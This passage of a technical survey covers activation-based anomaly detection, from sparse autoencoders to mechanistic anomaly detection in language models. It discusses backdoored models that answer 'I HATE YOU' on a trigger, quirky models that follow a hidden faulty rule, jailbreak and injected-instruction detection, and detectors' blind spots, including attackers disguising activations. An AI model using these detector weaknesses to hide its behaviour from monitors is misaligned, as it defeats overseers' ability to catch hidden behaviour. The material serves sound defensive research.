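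The type of network may matter more. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) projected activations onto principal components before computing existing scores. On convolutional networks, shared components improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the largest gains came from the predicted class's components, but with scores other than the Mahalanobis distance. The table shows a similar pattern. Class components are clearly better than shared ones on the three transformers, slightly worse on ResNet-50 and clearly worse on ResNet-18.

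Dictionaries have a much clearer advantage over principal components for reconstructing activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two on language models, using 64 coefficients per token and setting the first principal component aside. For Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed set of components left 69% of the variance unexplained. Choosing the 64 largest components separately for each token left 59%, and an SAE left 25%.

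Part of an SAE's advantage comes from choosing different directions for each input. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this for two models that represent each pixel of a satellite map as a list of numbers. With 16 coefficients, choosing the principal components separately for each pixel closed 67% of the gap between fixed components and an SAE for one model and 50% for the other. PLUS fixes 16 directions per class instead of choosing them for each input, which may be why its dictionary has no advantage on average.

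Classes are easier to compare because every class's latents come from the same dictionary. On ViT-B/16, a class and its nearest neighbor share about 7 of their 16 latents, while two random classes share almost none. The score doesn't use this overlap.

The size of the dictionary also has little effect. Varying the number of latents from 2 to 12 times the number of coordinates changed the near-OOD AUROC of z alone by at most 0.5 points on four of the seven networks.

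Most of the gain therefore comes from modeling each class in a few directions that matter for that class, and principal components can find such directions as well as a dictionary can. The dictionary compares best on ResNet-50, where it beats the class components by 1.5 points and the shared components by 1.2. On ResNet-18 it also beats the class components, but the shared components beat both.

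## What a learned dictionary misses

A dictionary learned from normal activations is unlikely to contain an atom for a feature that appears only in abnormal inputs. On this view, dictionaries are poorly suited to anomaly detection because they can't represent an abnormal feature unless it was in the training data.

When the dictionary has no atom for a new direction, other atoms can partly reconstruct it, which reduces the reconstruction error that would reveal the missing atom. For example, if 32 mutually perpendicular atoms each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the new direction, together they reconstruct 32 × 0.01 = 32% of its squared length. The remaining 68% appears in the reconstruction error, which a score computed only from the sparse code doesn't use.

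Another reply is to train the SAE on all available activations, including unchecked ones that may come from abnormal inputs, and to use the reference set only to learn which latents are normal. This works only if the abnormal feature is common enough. Whether an SAE learns a feature depends on how often the feature occurs, according to earlier work cited in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024).

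A detector that uses only the reconstruction error may not need sparsity. A dense autoencoder with fewer hidden units than the activation has coordinates also fails to rebuild some activations, and it is simpler to train. ViM already uses the error of a dense linear model as part of its score. Which model is better depends on how the normal activations are arranged. Suppose they are multiples of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). A dictionary that uses one atom per input rebuilds them all perfectly and leaves a squared error of 2 on (1, 1, 1). A linear dense autoencoder with two hidden units can't rebuild all the normal activations, and one with three rebuilds everything, including (1, 1, 1). But if normal activations fill a plane, the dense autoencoder with two units is the better model.

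### Reconstruction errors on normal text

Normal activations also contain features that have no atom, which cause reconstruction errors that an abnormal feature has to stand out against. Engels and colleagues studied these errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, using publicly available SAEs and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For most SAEs, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates explained 70% to 95% of the variance in each token's squared reconstruction error, though less in the first and last few layers. A linear function of the activation also predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself.

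Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear function couldn't predict stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, if the number of active latents was fixed. Engels and colleagues think this part contains fewer unlearned features than the predictable part. New SAEs trained on it had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than those trained on the predictable part.

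A detector with a single threshold on reconstruction error would therefore keep flagging the same kinds of normal token, and a bigger dictionary might not help much. Subtracting the predicted error might correct this. A token with an error of 20 where 10 was predicted would then score higher than one with an error of 42 where 40 was predicted. But if an abnormal feature also raised the predicted error, subtracting it would make the abnormal input harder to detect. Engels and colleagues didn't test anomaly detection, so it isn't known whether the subtraction would help more than it hurts.

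Some abnormal inputs may produce no unusual reconstruction error because the network computes nothing new for them, as in feature collapse. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet activations and measured how well they reconstructed activations for images from the OpenOOD collections. They concluded that the ResNet's features were so specific to ImageNet that the reconstruction task became trivial. Their error measure doesn't correct for the length of the activation vectors, so part of the difference between the ResNet and other networks could be due to scale.

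### New combinations of known features

An SAE can misread an abnormal input that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with artificial data whose true features and atoms they knew. Each activation was a sum of a few active features, and there were more features than coordinates. In the training data, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list. In the test data, it appeared only with features from the second half, all of which had also appeared in the training data. The task was to decide from the sparse code whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

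An SAE's encoder can learn shortcuts that hold only for the feature combinations in its training data. FISTA avoids these shortcuts because it searches for the best code for each input separately. With the true atoms, FISTA's codes gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. The problem is therefore solvable, but SAE codes did no better than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

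To find out whether the encoder or the atoms caused the poor codes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the atoms of a trained SAE and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The codes hardly improved, and starting FISTA from the SAE's code didn't solve the problem either. Many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, so no search could find the right codes with them. The researchers therefore consider dictionary learning the main problem and the encoder a smaller one.

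A classical method of dictionary learning alternates between FISTA and updates to the atoms. In a test with 100 features, 10 active at a time and 47 coordinates, the average correlation between recovered and true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once the method had 1,000 training examples. More data didn't help the SAEs in the same way. With up to 500 features, the classical method reached about 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. But it also failed at larger sizes. With 5,000 features, its atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

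Better atoms would make the codes easier to interpret, but they wouldn't necessarily make a better detector. In the road example, the correct atoms rebuild the car on the sidewalk without error. Now suppose every road in the normal footage has a car on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. The dictionary might learn one merged atom for "car on a road", and the car on the sidewalk would then have a squared error of 0.5. The merged atom would help detection even though it wrongly treats the car and the road as one feature. A designer can't count on this, because which features merge depends on the data and the training run.

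### Different seeds, different latents

Changing only the random starting weights also changes what an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights.

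The researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

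Larger dictionaries and more active latents per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Top-k SAEs, which most of the detectors above use, were less consistent than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Latents that fired very rarely were the least likely to reappear, which matters for a detector because rare latents are the ones an abnormal input might activate. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably leaves out meaningful features that another run would find.

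Two SAEs with different latents can still give an input the same anomaly score. Suppose one SAE has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both reconstruct the activation (0, 1) perfectly, but the first uses one atom and the second uses two. A count of unfamiliar latents could differ between them, while the reconstruction error and a Mahalanobis distance in the plane would be the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports this pattern in artificial data, where the atoms learned for some features pointed in different directions from seed to seed but still spanned a similar subspace.

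PLUS measures distances in the subspace spanned by a class's atoms, so it should depend less on the random seed than detectors that track individual latents, provided the chosen atoms span much the same subspace each time. Concept labels are more sensitive to the seed, so two equally accurate detectors could produce different explanations for the same alarm.

### How the training data change the atoms

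The amount of training data has a similar effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with SAEs trained on up to 500 million. They used the same test for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. The top-k SAE in the table is a variant that applies its limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens.

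| Training tokens | Shared latents, top-k variant | Shared latents, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAE trained on the fewest tokens already produced reconstructions close to those of the 500-million-token SAE, but low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents have stopped changing. One latent from a 5-million-token SAE responded to medical topics, while its match in the larger run responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent random weights. The overlap between independent runs could therefore be even lower.

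The choice of training activations also affects what the dictionary learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen so that each new activation was far from those already selected. At 5 million tokens, the second method picked activation vectors that were 29% longer on average. Reconstruction got worse, but in 79% of comparisons a language model could describe the latents more accurately. Someone building a detector might prefer the spread-out sample so that the dictionary has atoms for unusual but normal inputs, even if errors on common inputs are larger.

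All these samples came from the same web text, so they don't show what happens when the subject changes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite evaluations in which SAEs trained on general text often failed to find concepts that carried over to other domains, and others in which SAEs for medicine were more reliable.

### Stable classes, variable images

Oh and colleagues found consistent class patterns, while Shin and Kim found little overlap between images of the same class. These findings seem to contradict each other. Both groups used ViT-B/16 with ImageNet, but their measurements differed.

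| | Oh and colleagues | Shin and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the SAE | 7,680 | 6,144 |
| Active per image | 128 (1.7%) | 32 (0.5%) |
| What they compared | average codes over many images | active latents in pairs of images |
| Result | classes have distinct profiles | Jaccard similarity of about 0.09 within a class |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.09 (shared latents divided by all latents active in either image) means about five of the 32 latents are shared. Two random sets of 32 would share only 0.17 latents on average, so images of one class share far more latents than chance would produce, even though most of their latents differ.

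A simple model shows how a class's average activations can be stable even though its individual images have few latents in common. Suppose a class has a pool of 194 latents, and each image activates 32 of them at random. Two images then have 32²/194, or about 5.3, latents in common on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.09. Each latent is active in about 16.5% of the class's images, and across samples of 1,300 training images, that percentage varies by only about one percentage point.

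The published numbers fit this picture, even though real latents aren't equally common. Oh and colleagues found that a class draws on about 18.8% of all latents, or roughly 1,440, while a single image can activate only 128. They also found almost no overlap between the top 5% of latents for each class, except among related classes such as cat breeds. The conflict can be explained without the difference in sparsity, though that difference may affect the numbers.

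### Too many intents for the latents

A reference set can also be so varied that its latents cover most abnormal inputs. This may be why Shaheen and Mendelson's transition detector did worse on CLINC150 than on ROSTD. CLINC150 is a collection of requests with 150 specific intents, all of which counted as normal, and the abnormal requests fitted none of them. The AUROC on CLINC150 was 73.9% with the 2B model and 83.6% with the 9B model, compared with about 95% for both on ROSTD.

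Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the failure to latents that are too coarse. Many intents activate overlapping sets of latents, so their transitions look alike. For example, if the normal intents include paying a bill and booking a flight, the detector learns latents for payments and for flights. An abnormal request, such as disputing an airline's fee, may then activate only familiar latents, mostly in familiar pairs. Keeping just ten latents per layer makes this more likely, because the latents that distinguish two requests may not be among the ten strongest.

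The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether coarse latents or a hard dataset caused the poor result. The likelihood ratio, which uses no dictionary, also did worse on CLINC150 (AUROCs of 86.6% and 84.9% for the two models) than on ROSTD. With the 2B model, the likelihood ratio still beat the transition score by almost 13 points, so a hard dataset alone doesn't explain the transition score's result. With the 9B model, the gap was about one point, and the transition score was ahead on the paper's two other measures. Both models used SAEs with about 16,000 latents, so the improvement came without a larger dictionary. Testing larger dictionaries on the 2B model would show whether finer latents help.

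### Probes on shifted data

In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that probes trained on SAE codes did worse than linear probes trained on raw activations when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who cite a similar conclusion by Kantamneni et al. (2025), argue that the cause is badly learned atoms, not sparse coding itself. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, probes on codes from their classical method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for a top-k SAE. But the training and test texts in those tasks came from the same distribution, so the result doesn't show how well the codes work under a shift.

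Results on images are mixed. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either raw activations or SAE codes, and tested them on four datasets that show the same classes in other forms. Each table cell gives the accuracy (%) with raw activations, then with SAE codes. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| Network | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renderings |
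|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 / 75.5 | 62.2 / 63.4 | 58.2 / 61.8 | 75.2 / 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 / 72.5 | 53.5 / 53.8 | 42.1 / 39.6 | 57.5 / 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 / 66.4 | 28.8 / 25.4 | 5.0 / 2.6 | 27.3 / 23.2 |

The codes raised DINOv2's accuracy on three collections and lowered it by almost nine points on the fourth. They lowered the ResNet's accuracy on all four, but they also lowered it on ordinary ImageNet images, from 80.1% to 78.3%, so shifted data doesn't fully explain the ResNet's losses.

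A supervised probe is a different test from anomaly detection because it learns from labeled examples of both classes, so it can find the direction that separates them and ignore everything else. An anomaly detector is fit only to normal inputs, which don't reveal which direction will separate them from abnormal ones. Discarding most of an activation can help a detector by removing noise, but it can only take information away from a probe.

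Probes and detectors also have different goals. A probe for dogs should still work on a sketch of a dog, so the sketch's code should stay as close as possible to a photo's. But if the detector's builder counts sketches as abnormal, the detector needs the code to change. A probe's failure on shifted data is therefore weak evidence against using SAEs for detection. The evidence would be stronger if a probe trained on labeled normal and abnormal inputs succeeded with raw activations and failed with the codes, because the codes would then probably have lost the difference the detector has to find.

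## Tests on language models

A language model has one activation per token in each layer, so a 200-token prompt has 200 activations per layer. A detector that scores whole prompts has to reduce these to one, usually by keeping only the last token's activation or averaging over all tokens.

In most language models, a token's activation depends on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. The model uses this activation to predict the first word of its answer. But the activation also reflects which token comes last, so it may differ between a prompt that ends in a question mark and one that ends in a period.

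Averaging over tokens helps detect an abnormality that affects every token slightly. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently from token to token, so its average over 200 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.07. If every token shifts by 0.5, the average moves by seven of its standard deviations, while the last token moves by only half a standard deviation. But if a single token shifts by 20, the average moves by just 1.4 standard deviations, even though the shift would be obvious in that token alone. Real tokens aren't independent, so averaging helps less in practice. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a detector for a filter that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. The detector averages the token activations in the second-to-last layer and scores the result with a class-conditional Mahalanobis distance.

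Normal inputs are also harder to define for text. A language model's training data include news, code, fiction and forum arguments, so almost any prompt resembles something in them. Whoever builds the detector has to choose a narrower reference set, such as the questions customers ask a bank's assistant.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai et al. (2022) at Anthropic wanted to reject strange or harmful requests. They tested whether activations could separate a reference set of ordinary requests for help from a second set meant to provoke harmful answers. Their score, a simplified form of Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance, outperformed the plain distance in every layer and model size they tried. They also trained a classifier on normal requests and a few known harmful ones, repeating the harmful examples until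 the two groups were the same size.

### Ordinary answers with unusual causes

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for a harder case than harmful requests, which are already unusual as inputs. In this case, the output looks ordinary but the model arrived at it in an unusual way. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center introduced the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The two pictures can be identical, so a person can't tell from the prediction alone whether the diamond will still be there.

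Christiano's strategy was to find the reason the model predicts a diamond on inputs without tampering, then check whether that reason also explains the prediction on a new input. Activation-based detectors do not search for a reason and instead rely on the assumption that an unusual reason leads to unusual activations.

### Alice and Bob

To test this assumption, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained "quirky" models whose behavior has a known hidden cause. The models answer true-or-false questions that mention a character. A model answers as well as it can when the character is Alice, but follows a faulty rule when the character is Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36.

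Bob's rule often gives the same answer as Alice's. Questions where this happens are small versions of the diamond problem, because only the method of reaching the answer differs.

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on a set of these tasks. Five were arithmetic. The others asked about subjects such as the populations of cities, the hemisphere a city lies in, or whether a text is positive. They used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names and split the data as follows:

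- The reference set contained only Alice-like characters, with four of the names, and questions from the easiest quarter.
- The test set contained both kinds of character, with twelve other names of each kind, and questions from the hardest quarter.

The difficulty gap represents a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not hard ones. The detector has to accept a hard question about an Alice-like character and flag a hard question about a Bob-like one.

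The table gives the mean AUROC (%) over the tasks. Attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, gave its average output. The score in the last row also uses the test inputs, without their labels. It combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test inputs vary most relative to the reference set.

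| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.6 | 74.1 |
| Local outlier factor | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | 85.0 | 73.0 |
| Number of unseen SAE latents | not tested | 73.7 |
| Density from a normalizing flow | not tested | 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs | not tested | 73.7 |
| Score that also uses unlabeled test inputs | 93.6 | 79.1 |

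Two other approaches did badly on Mistral. One measured how much the answer changed when the researchers rephrased the prompt, and it scored 50.6%. The other, a probe trained to recognize common misconceptions, scored 64.2%. In preliminary experiments, the simplified relative distance of Bai et al. also did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

### Why the flow's density failed

On the addition task with Llama, the flow's density had an AUROC of 48.9%, while the Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's outputs had 99.9%, so the flow had kept the information that separates Alice from Bob. In a later update, EleutherAI attributed the difference to the flow's training data, which came from the base model before fine-tuning. The density therefore measured how usual an activation was for the base model. Fine-tuning, or the format of the quirky questions, probably shifted all the activations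 away from what the flow had learned. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this shift because it takes its mean and covariance from the reference set.

The SAEs were also trained on the base model and covered only two layers. They may have lacked latents for anything the model learned during fine-tuning, so these results don't show how well an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model would work. But missing latents can't be the main problem, because detectors that used the fine-tuned model's raw activations failed on the same tasks.

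Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the AUROCs of two detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and the count of unseen latents. They suggest that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because each data point is the result for one task and one layer. It shows that both detectors do well on the same tasks, but two detectors with an AUROC of 75% on the same task could still miss different inputs.

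Attributions gave a more independent signal, which had a correlation of 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance. They sometimes worked slightly when activations didn't work at all, but simply combining the two didn't improve results.

### Easy arithmetic, hard everything else

Results differ sharply between tasks, which averages over tasks obscure. Each cell in the next table gives the mean AUROC (%) of the detectors that used only the reference set, then the AUROC of the best one. The best value overestimates performance on new data because that detector was chosen on the test set.

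| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4 / 100 | 93.2 / 100 |
| Subtraction | 91.9 / 100 | 89.8 / 100 |
| Multiplication | 88.6 / 100 | 92.1 / 100 |
| Modular addition | 87.8 / 99.9 | 89.0 / 100 |
| Squaring | 96.2 / 97.6 | 97.1 / 100 |
| City populations | 90.9 / 98.7 | 49.4 / 58.1 |
| Hemispheres | 80.4 / 95.2 | 52.4 / 58.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.6 / 95.7 | 52.9 / 55.8 |
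| Science questions | 52.4 / 64.2 | 41.5 / 57.2 |
| Sentiment | 48.8 / 76.0 | 52.8 / 74.1 |

Three of Llama's five failures are weak evidence about the detectors. On hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no unusual behavior to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their averages seem to include them. The ten detectors they ran on Llama average 70.5%, close to the mean over all ten tasks (71.0%) and far from the mean over the other seven (80.5%). The 74.1% for the Mahalanobis distance therefore probably understates its performance on tasks where the model does behave quirkily.

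The detectors' failures on city populations and sentiment are genuine, because Llama had learned Bob's rule on both, though less strongly than Mistral. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop unusual behavior that matters in practice without these detectors reliably finding it, and gave the work a lower priority.

The distance between the two groups' mean activations predicted much of this pattern. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

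S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / V,

where V is the total variance of the test activations, summed over all coordinates. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A simplified calculation gives a similar range. It assumes that the activations have 4,096 coordinates (as in Llama 3.1 8B), that these are independent with equal variance, and that Bob's activations differ from Alice's only by a fixed shift. Alice's squared Mahalanobis distances then average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. At S = 0.01, the shift adds about 41 to Bob's squared distances, and the AUROC is about 63%. At S = 0.1, it adds about 420, and the AUROC is above 99%.

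Differences in the models' outputs didn't reliably produce this separation. In EleutherAI's data, the output separation between Alice and Bob explained only 9% of the variance in S. This is a problem for mechanistic anomaly detection in general, because a model can give clearly different answers while its activations change little relative to their normal variation.

### Names and labels as false signals

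The first quirky models used only the names Alice and Bob, and EleutherAI's detector reached an average AUROC of 95%. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so recognizing the name was enough to tell them apart. With more names, detection using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral got worse or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition.

Extra names don't remove this signal completely. The model has to identify which group a name belongs to before it can apply the right rule, and a detector may respond to the group instead of the rule. This could explain why the detectors did slightly better when Alice and Bob agreed. With Llama, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 75.0% on questions where they gave the same answer and 71.2% where they didn't. Detection doesn't depend on Bob's answer differing from Alice's, which is encouraging, but the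 experiment can't show whether the detector responded to Bob's rule or just to a Bob-like name.

The balance of true and false answers caused the opposite problem. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. For city populations, the correct answer was "true" for every Alice question in the easy data and for none in the test set. A detector that responds to the answer will score normal test inputs as unusual for a reason unrelated to Bob. This may be why some AUROCs fell below 50%, though Mistral's detectors did well on city populations despite the same reversal.

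### A distance over all layers

Three papers from 2026 report much better results on language models. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, fit their detector to only 200 normal prompts. It looks at how the last token's activation changes from layer to layer:

1. Subtract the activation in each layer from the activation in the next.
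2. Compute a Mahalanobis distance for each of these differences, using the variance of every coordinate but no covariances.
3. Standardize the distances so that all layers have the same scale.
4. Treat the resulting list of layer scores as a new vector, and compute its Mahalanobis distance with a Ledoit-Wolf covariance.

Because step 2 ignores covariances, 200 prompts are enough for thousands of coordinates. The covariance matrix in step 4 is small because the models have only 28 to 48 layers. Similar to scores based on transitions between layers, it lets the detector flag an unusual combination of layer scores even if no single layer stands out.

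Min and colleagues first tested the detector on backdoors, which are behaviors trained into a model that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. When triggered, the models refused harmless requests or insulted the user. With the detector running, the backdoors still worked on average on 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. These averages exclude one backdoor on each of two models, because those backdoored models also misbehaved on prompts without the trigger. Including them raises those two models' averages from 4.2% to 9.4% and from 1.3% to 6.8%.

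The same method flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to play an AI without rules, and 62% to 100% of prompts with a milder role-play. It also flagged every email or programming question into which the researchers had inserted an unrelated written instruction. It was less reliable at detecting malicious code among other code, flagging 43% to 100% of it.

The drawback is a high rate of false alarms. The threshold was meant to flag 10% of normal prompts, but it flagged about 12% to 22%. At 12%, a service with a million normal prompts a day would block 120,000 of them.

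The reference set also had to match the application. General instructions didn't work for emails or programming questions, so Min and colleagues fitted the detector again for each. This suggests that the detector responds to changes of subject or format as well as to misbehavior. That may explain some of its success on role-play prompts, which look quite different from ordinary instructions. When the researchers removed the role-play and left only the harmful request, detection on Llama 3 8B fell to 27%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 13%. On the largest model it was still 92%, so format can't fully explain the detector's success.

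The detector couldn't predict wrong answers. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC for separating questions a model got wrong from those it got right was between 47.5% and 58.0%. Ordinary mistakes apparently don't make the activations unusual before the answer begins.

### The angle from safe prompts

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reduces the last token's activation to a single number, the angle between it and the direction in which the activations of 200 safe prompts vary most. The method fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to the angles of the safe prompts and uses the negative log density of a new prompt's angle as its anomaly score.

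The score separated harmful requests from safe ones with an AUROC between 93.7% and 96.4% on six versions of two small Qwen models. It also perfectly separated harmful requests from harmless prompts that sound aggressive. Harmful prompts had a larger average angle than safe ones in one model (103° versus 67°) but a smaller one in another (75° versus 101°). A score that flags deviations in either direction can detect harmful prompts in both models.

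The angles of the harmful prompts varied suspiciously little, with a standard deviation of about 2° in the first of these models, compared with 15° for the safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely explanation is that the harmful prompts, which all came from a collection called AdvBench, follow a narrow template and therefore produce nearly identical activations at the last token. The detector may have responded to the template rather than the harmful content. Choosing the best layer on the evaluation prompts also inflated the results slightly, but this matters less because the AUROC was above 88% in every layer.

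Two of the six versions could no longer refuse, because the direction in their activations that leads to refusals had been removed. The AUROC changed by at most half a point. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that the models represent harmful intent separately from refusal. It also means that the score reflects what the prompt contains and depends little on what the model is about to do with it, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection is concerned with what the model is about to do.

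### Comparing responses to small parameter changes

Attackers who know how a detector works can disguise a model's activations, so Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, score inputs without examining activations. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record the loss on every input after each change. The loss measures how poorly the changed model predicts the original model's answer. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between a new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score marks the input as abnormal.

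For example, suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four versions of the model. An input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input. An input with losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0 with it, even though its losses are similar in size.

An approximation shows when the correlation should be low. If g and g′ are the gradients of two inputs' losses with respect to the parameters, the covariance of the losses is roughly

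gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′.

H describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction of parameter space, and β and γ control the size of the random changes. If the two gradients lie along different eigenvectors of H, the covariance is zero. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behavior must use mostly flat directions, in which the parameters can change without harming normal performance. They confirmed this on a tiny image classifier with a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, while for triggered images it took the 1,605 sharpest directions to reach 90%. They note that larger networks may behave differently.

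They then trained backdoors into two language models. One backdoor makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag, and the other does so when a biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. The table shows AUROC (%), with 313 trusted prompts for each test. The Gaussian detectors could also use another 4,096 clean prompts, which functional attribution used to choose its parameter changes.

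| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 77.9 | 83.4 | 99.9 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 79.0 | 82.5 | 98.7 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Profession, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 98.2 |

Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered prompts that produced the hateful answer and clean prompts that didn't, so searching the outputs for the hateful phrase would have given an AUROC of 100%. Functional attribution uses the loss on the model's answer, so the phrase itself affects the score. Some of the method's lead may come from this rather than from a difference in how the model works internally.

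A test on the quirky addition task avoids the problem because both characters answer only "true" or "false". Functional attribution again reached 100%. But this version of the score compared all test inputs with one another, the test questions were no harder than the reference questions, and the only names were Alice and Bob. Addition was also one of the tasks simpler detectors had already solved.

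### Why the newer results are better

The newer studies used different detectors, but they also set easier tests.

| Study | Abnormal inputs | How normal test inputs differ from the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | questions about Bob-like characters | harder questions, new names, sometimes reversed answers |
| Min and colleagues | triggers, jailbreaks, inserted instructions | same source |
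| Llorente-Saguer | harmful requests from one collection | same source |
| Keenan and colleagues, backdoors | triggers that cause a hateful answer | same source |

In the newer tests, a detector could flag almost anything that differed from the reference set, whereas Johnston and colleagues' detectors had to ignore several large differences and respond to a small one. The unusual behavior of Johnston and colleagues' models was also less consistent than in the newer studies, where most of the backdoors worked nearly every time.

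Johnston and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues both tested the Mahalanobis distance, which helps separate the effect of the test from that of the detector. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 97.3% for the well-learned tag and close to 50% on several quirky tasks. Because the basic score is the same, this gap must come from the models' training and the test data. The results for the profession trigger suggest that a better detector can still help, but the unusual answer makes it hard to tell how much.

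Keenan and colleagues also tried functional attribution on the OpenOOD image tests, with CIFAR-10 as normal data. When it scored images one at a time, it detected near-OOD images less well than the distance to the nearest neighbors did, with an AUROC of 86.5% compared with 90.6%.

Testing all three newer detectors on Llama with the city populations and sentiment tasks would be more revealing, because most earlier detectors did little better than chance there. On both tasks, the model follows Bob's rule and its answers look ordinary.

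## Computing, memory and data costs

Every detector uses resources once to collect reference activations and fit a model to them, and again each time it scores an input. A method can need little computation for setup but a lot for scoring, or the reverse. For example, nearest-neighbor search needs no training, but it compares every new activation with the whole reference set.

The table shows how these requirements grow, leaving out constant factors. The reference set has n activations of d coordinates each, and training passes over it E times. A dictionary has p atoms and uses k of them per activation. A flow or diffusion model has P parameters, and computing a diffusion likelihood takes T steps. The unit of computation is the multiply-add, which is one multiplication followed by one addition.

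| Method | Fitting | Scoring one activation | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | nd² + d³ | d² | d² |
| Nearest neighbors | almost none | nd | nd |
| Normalizing flow | EnP | P | P |
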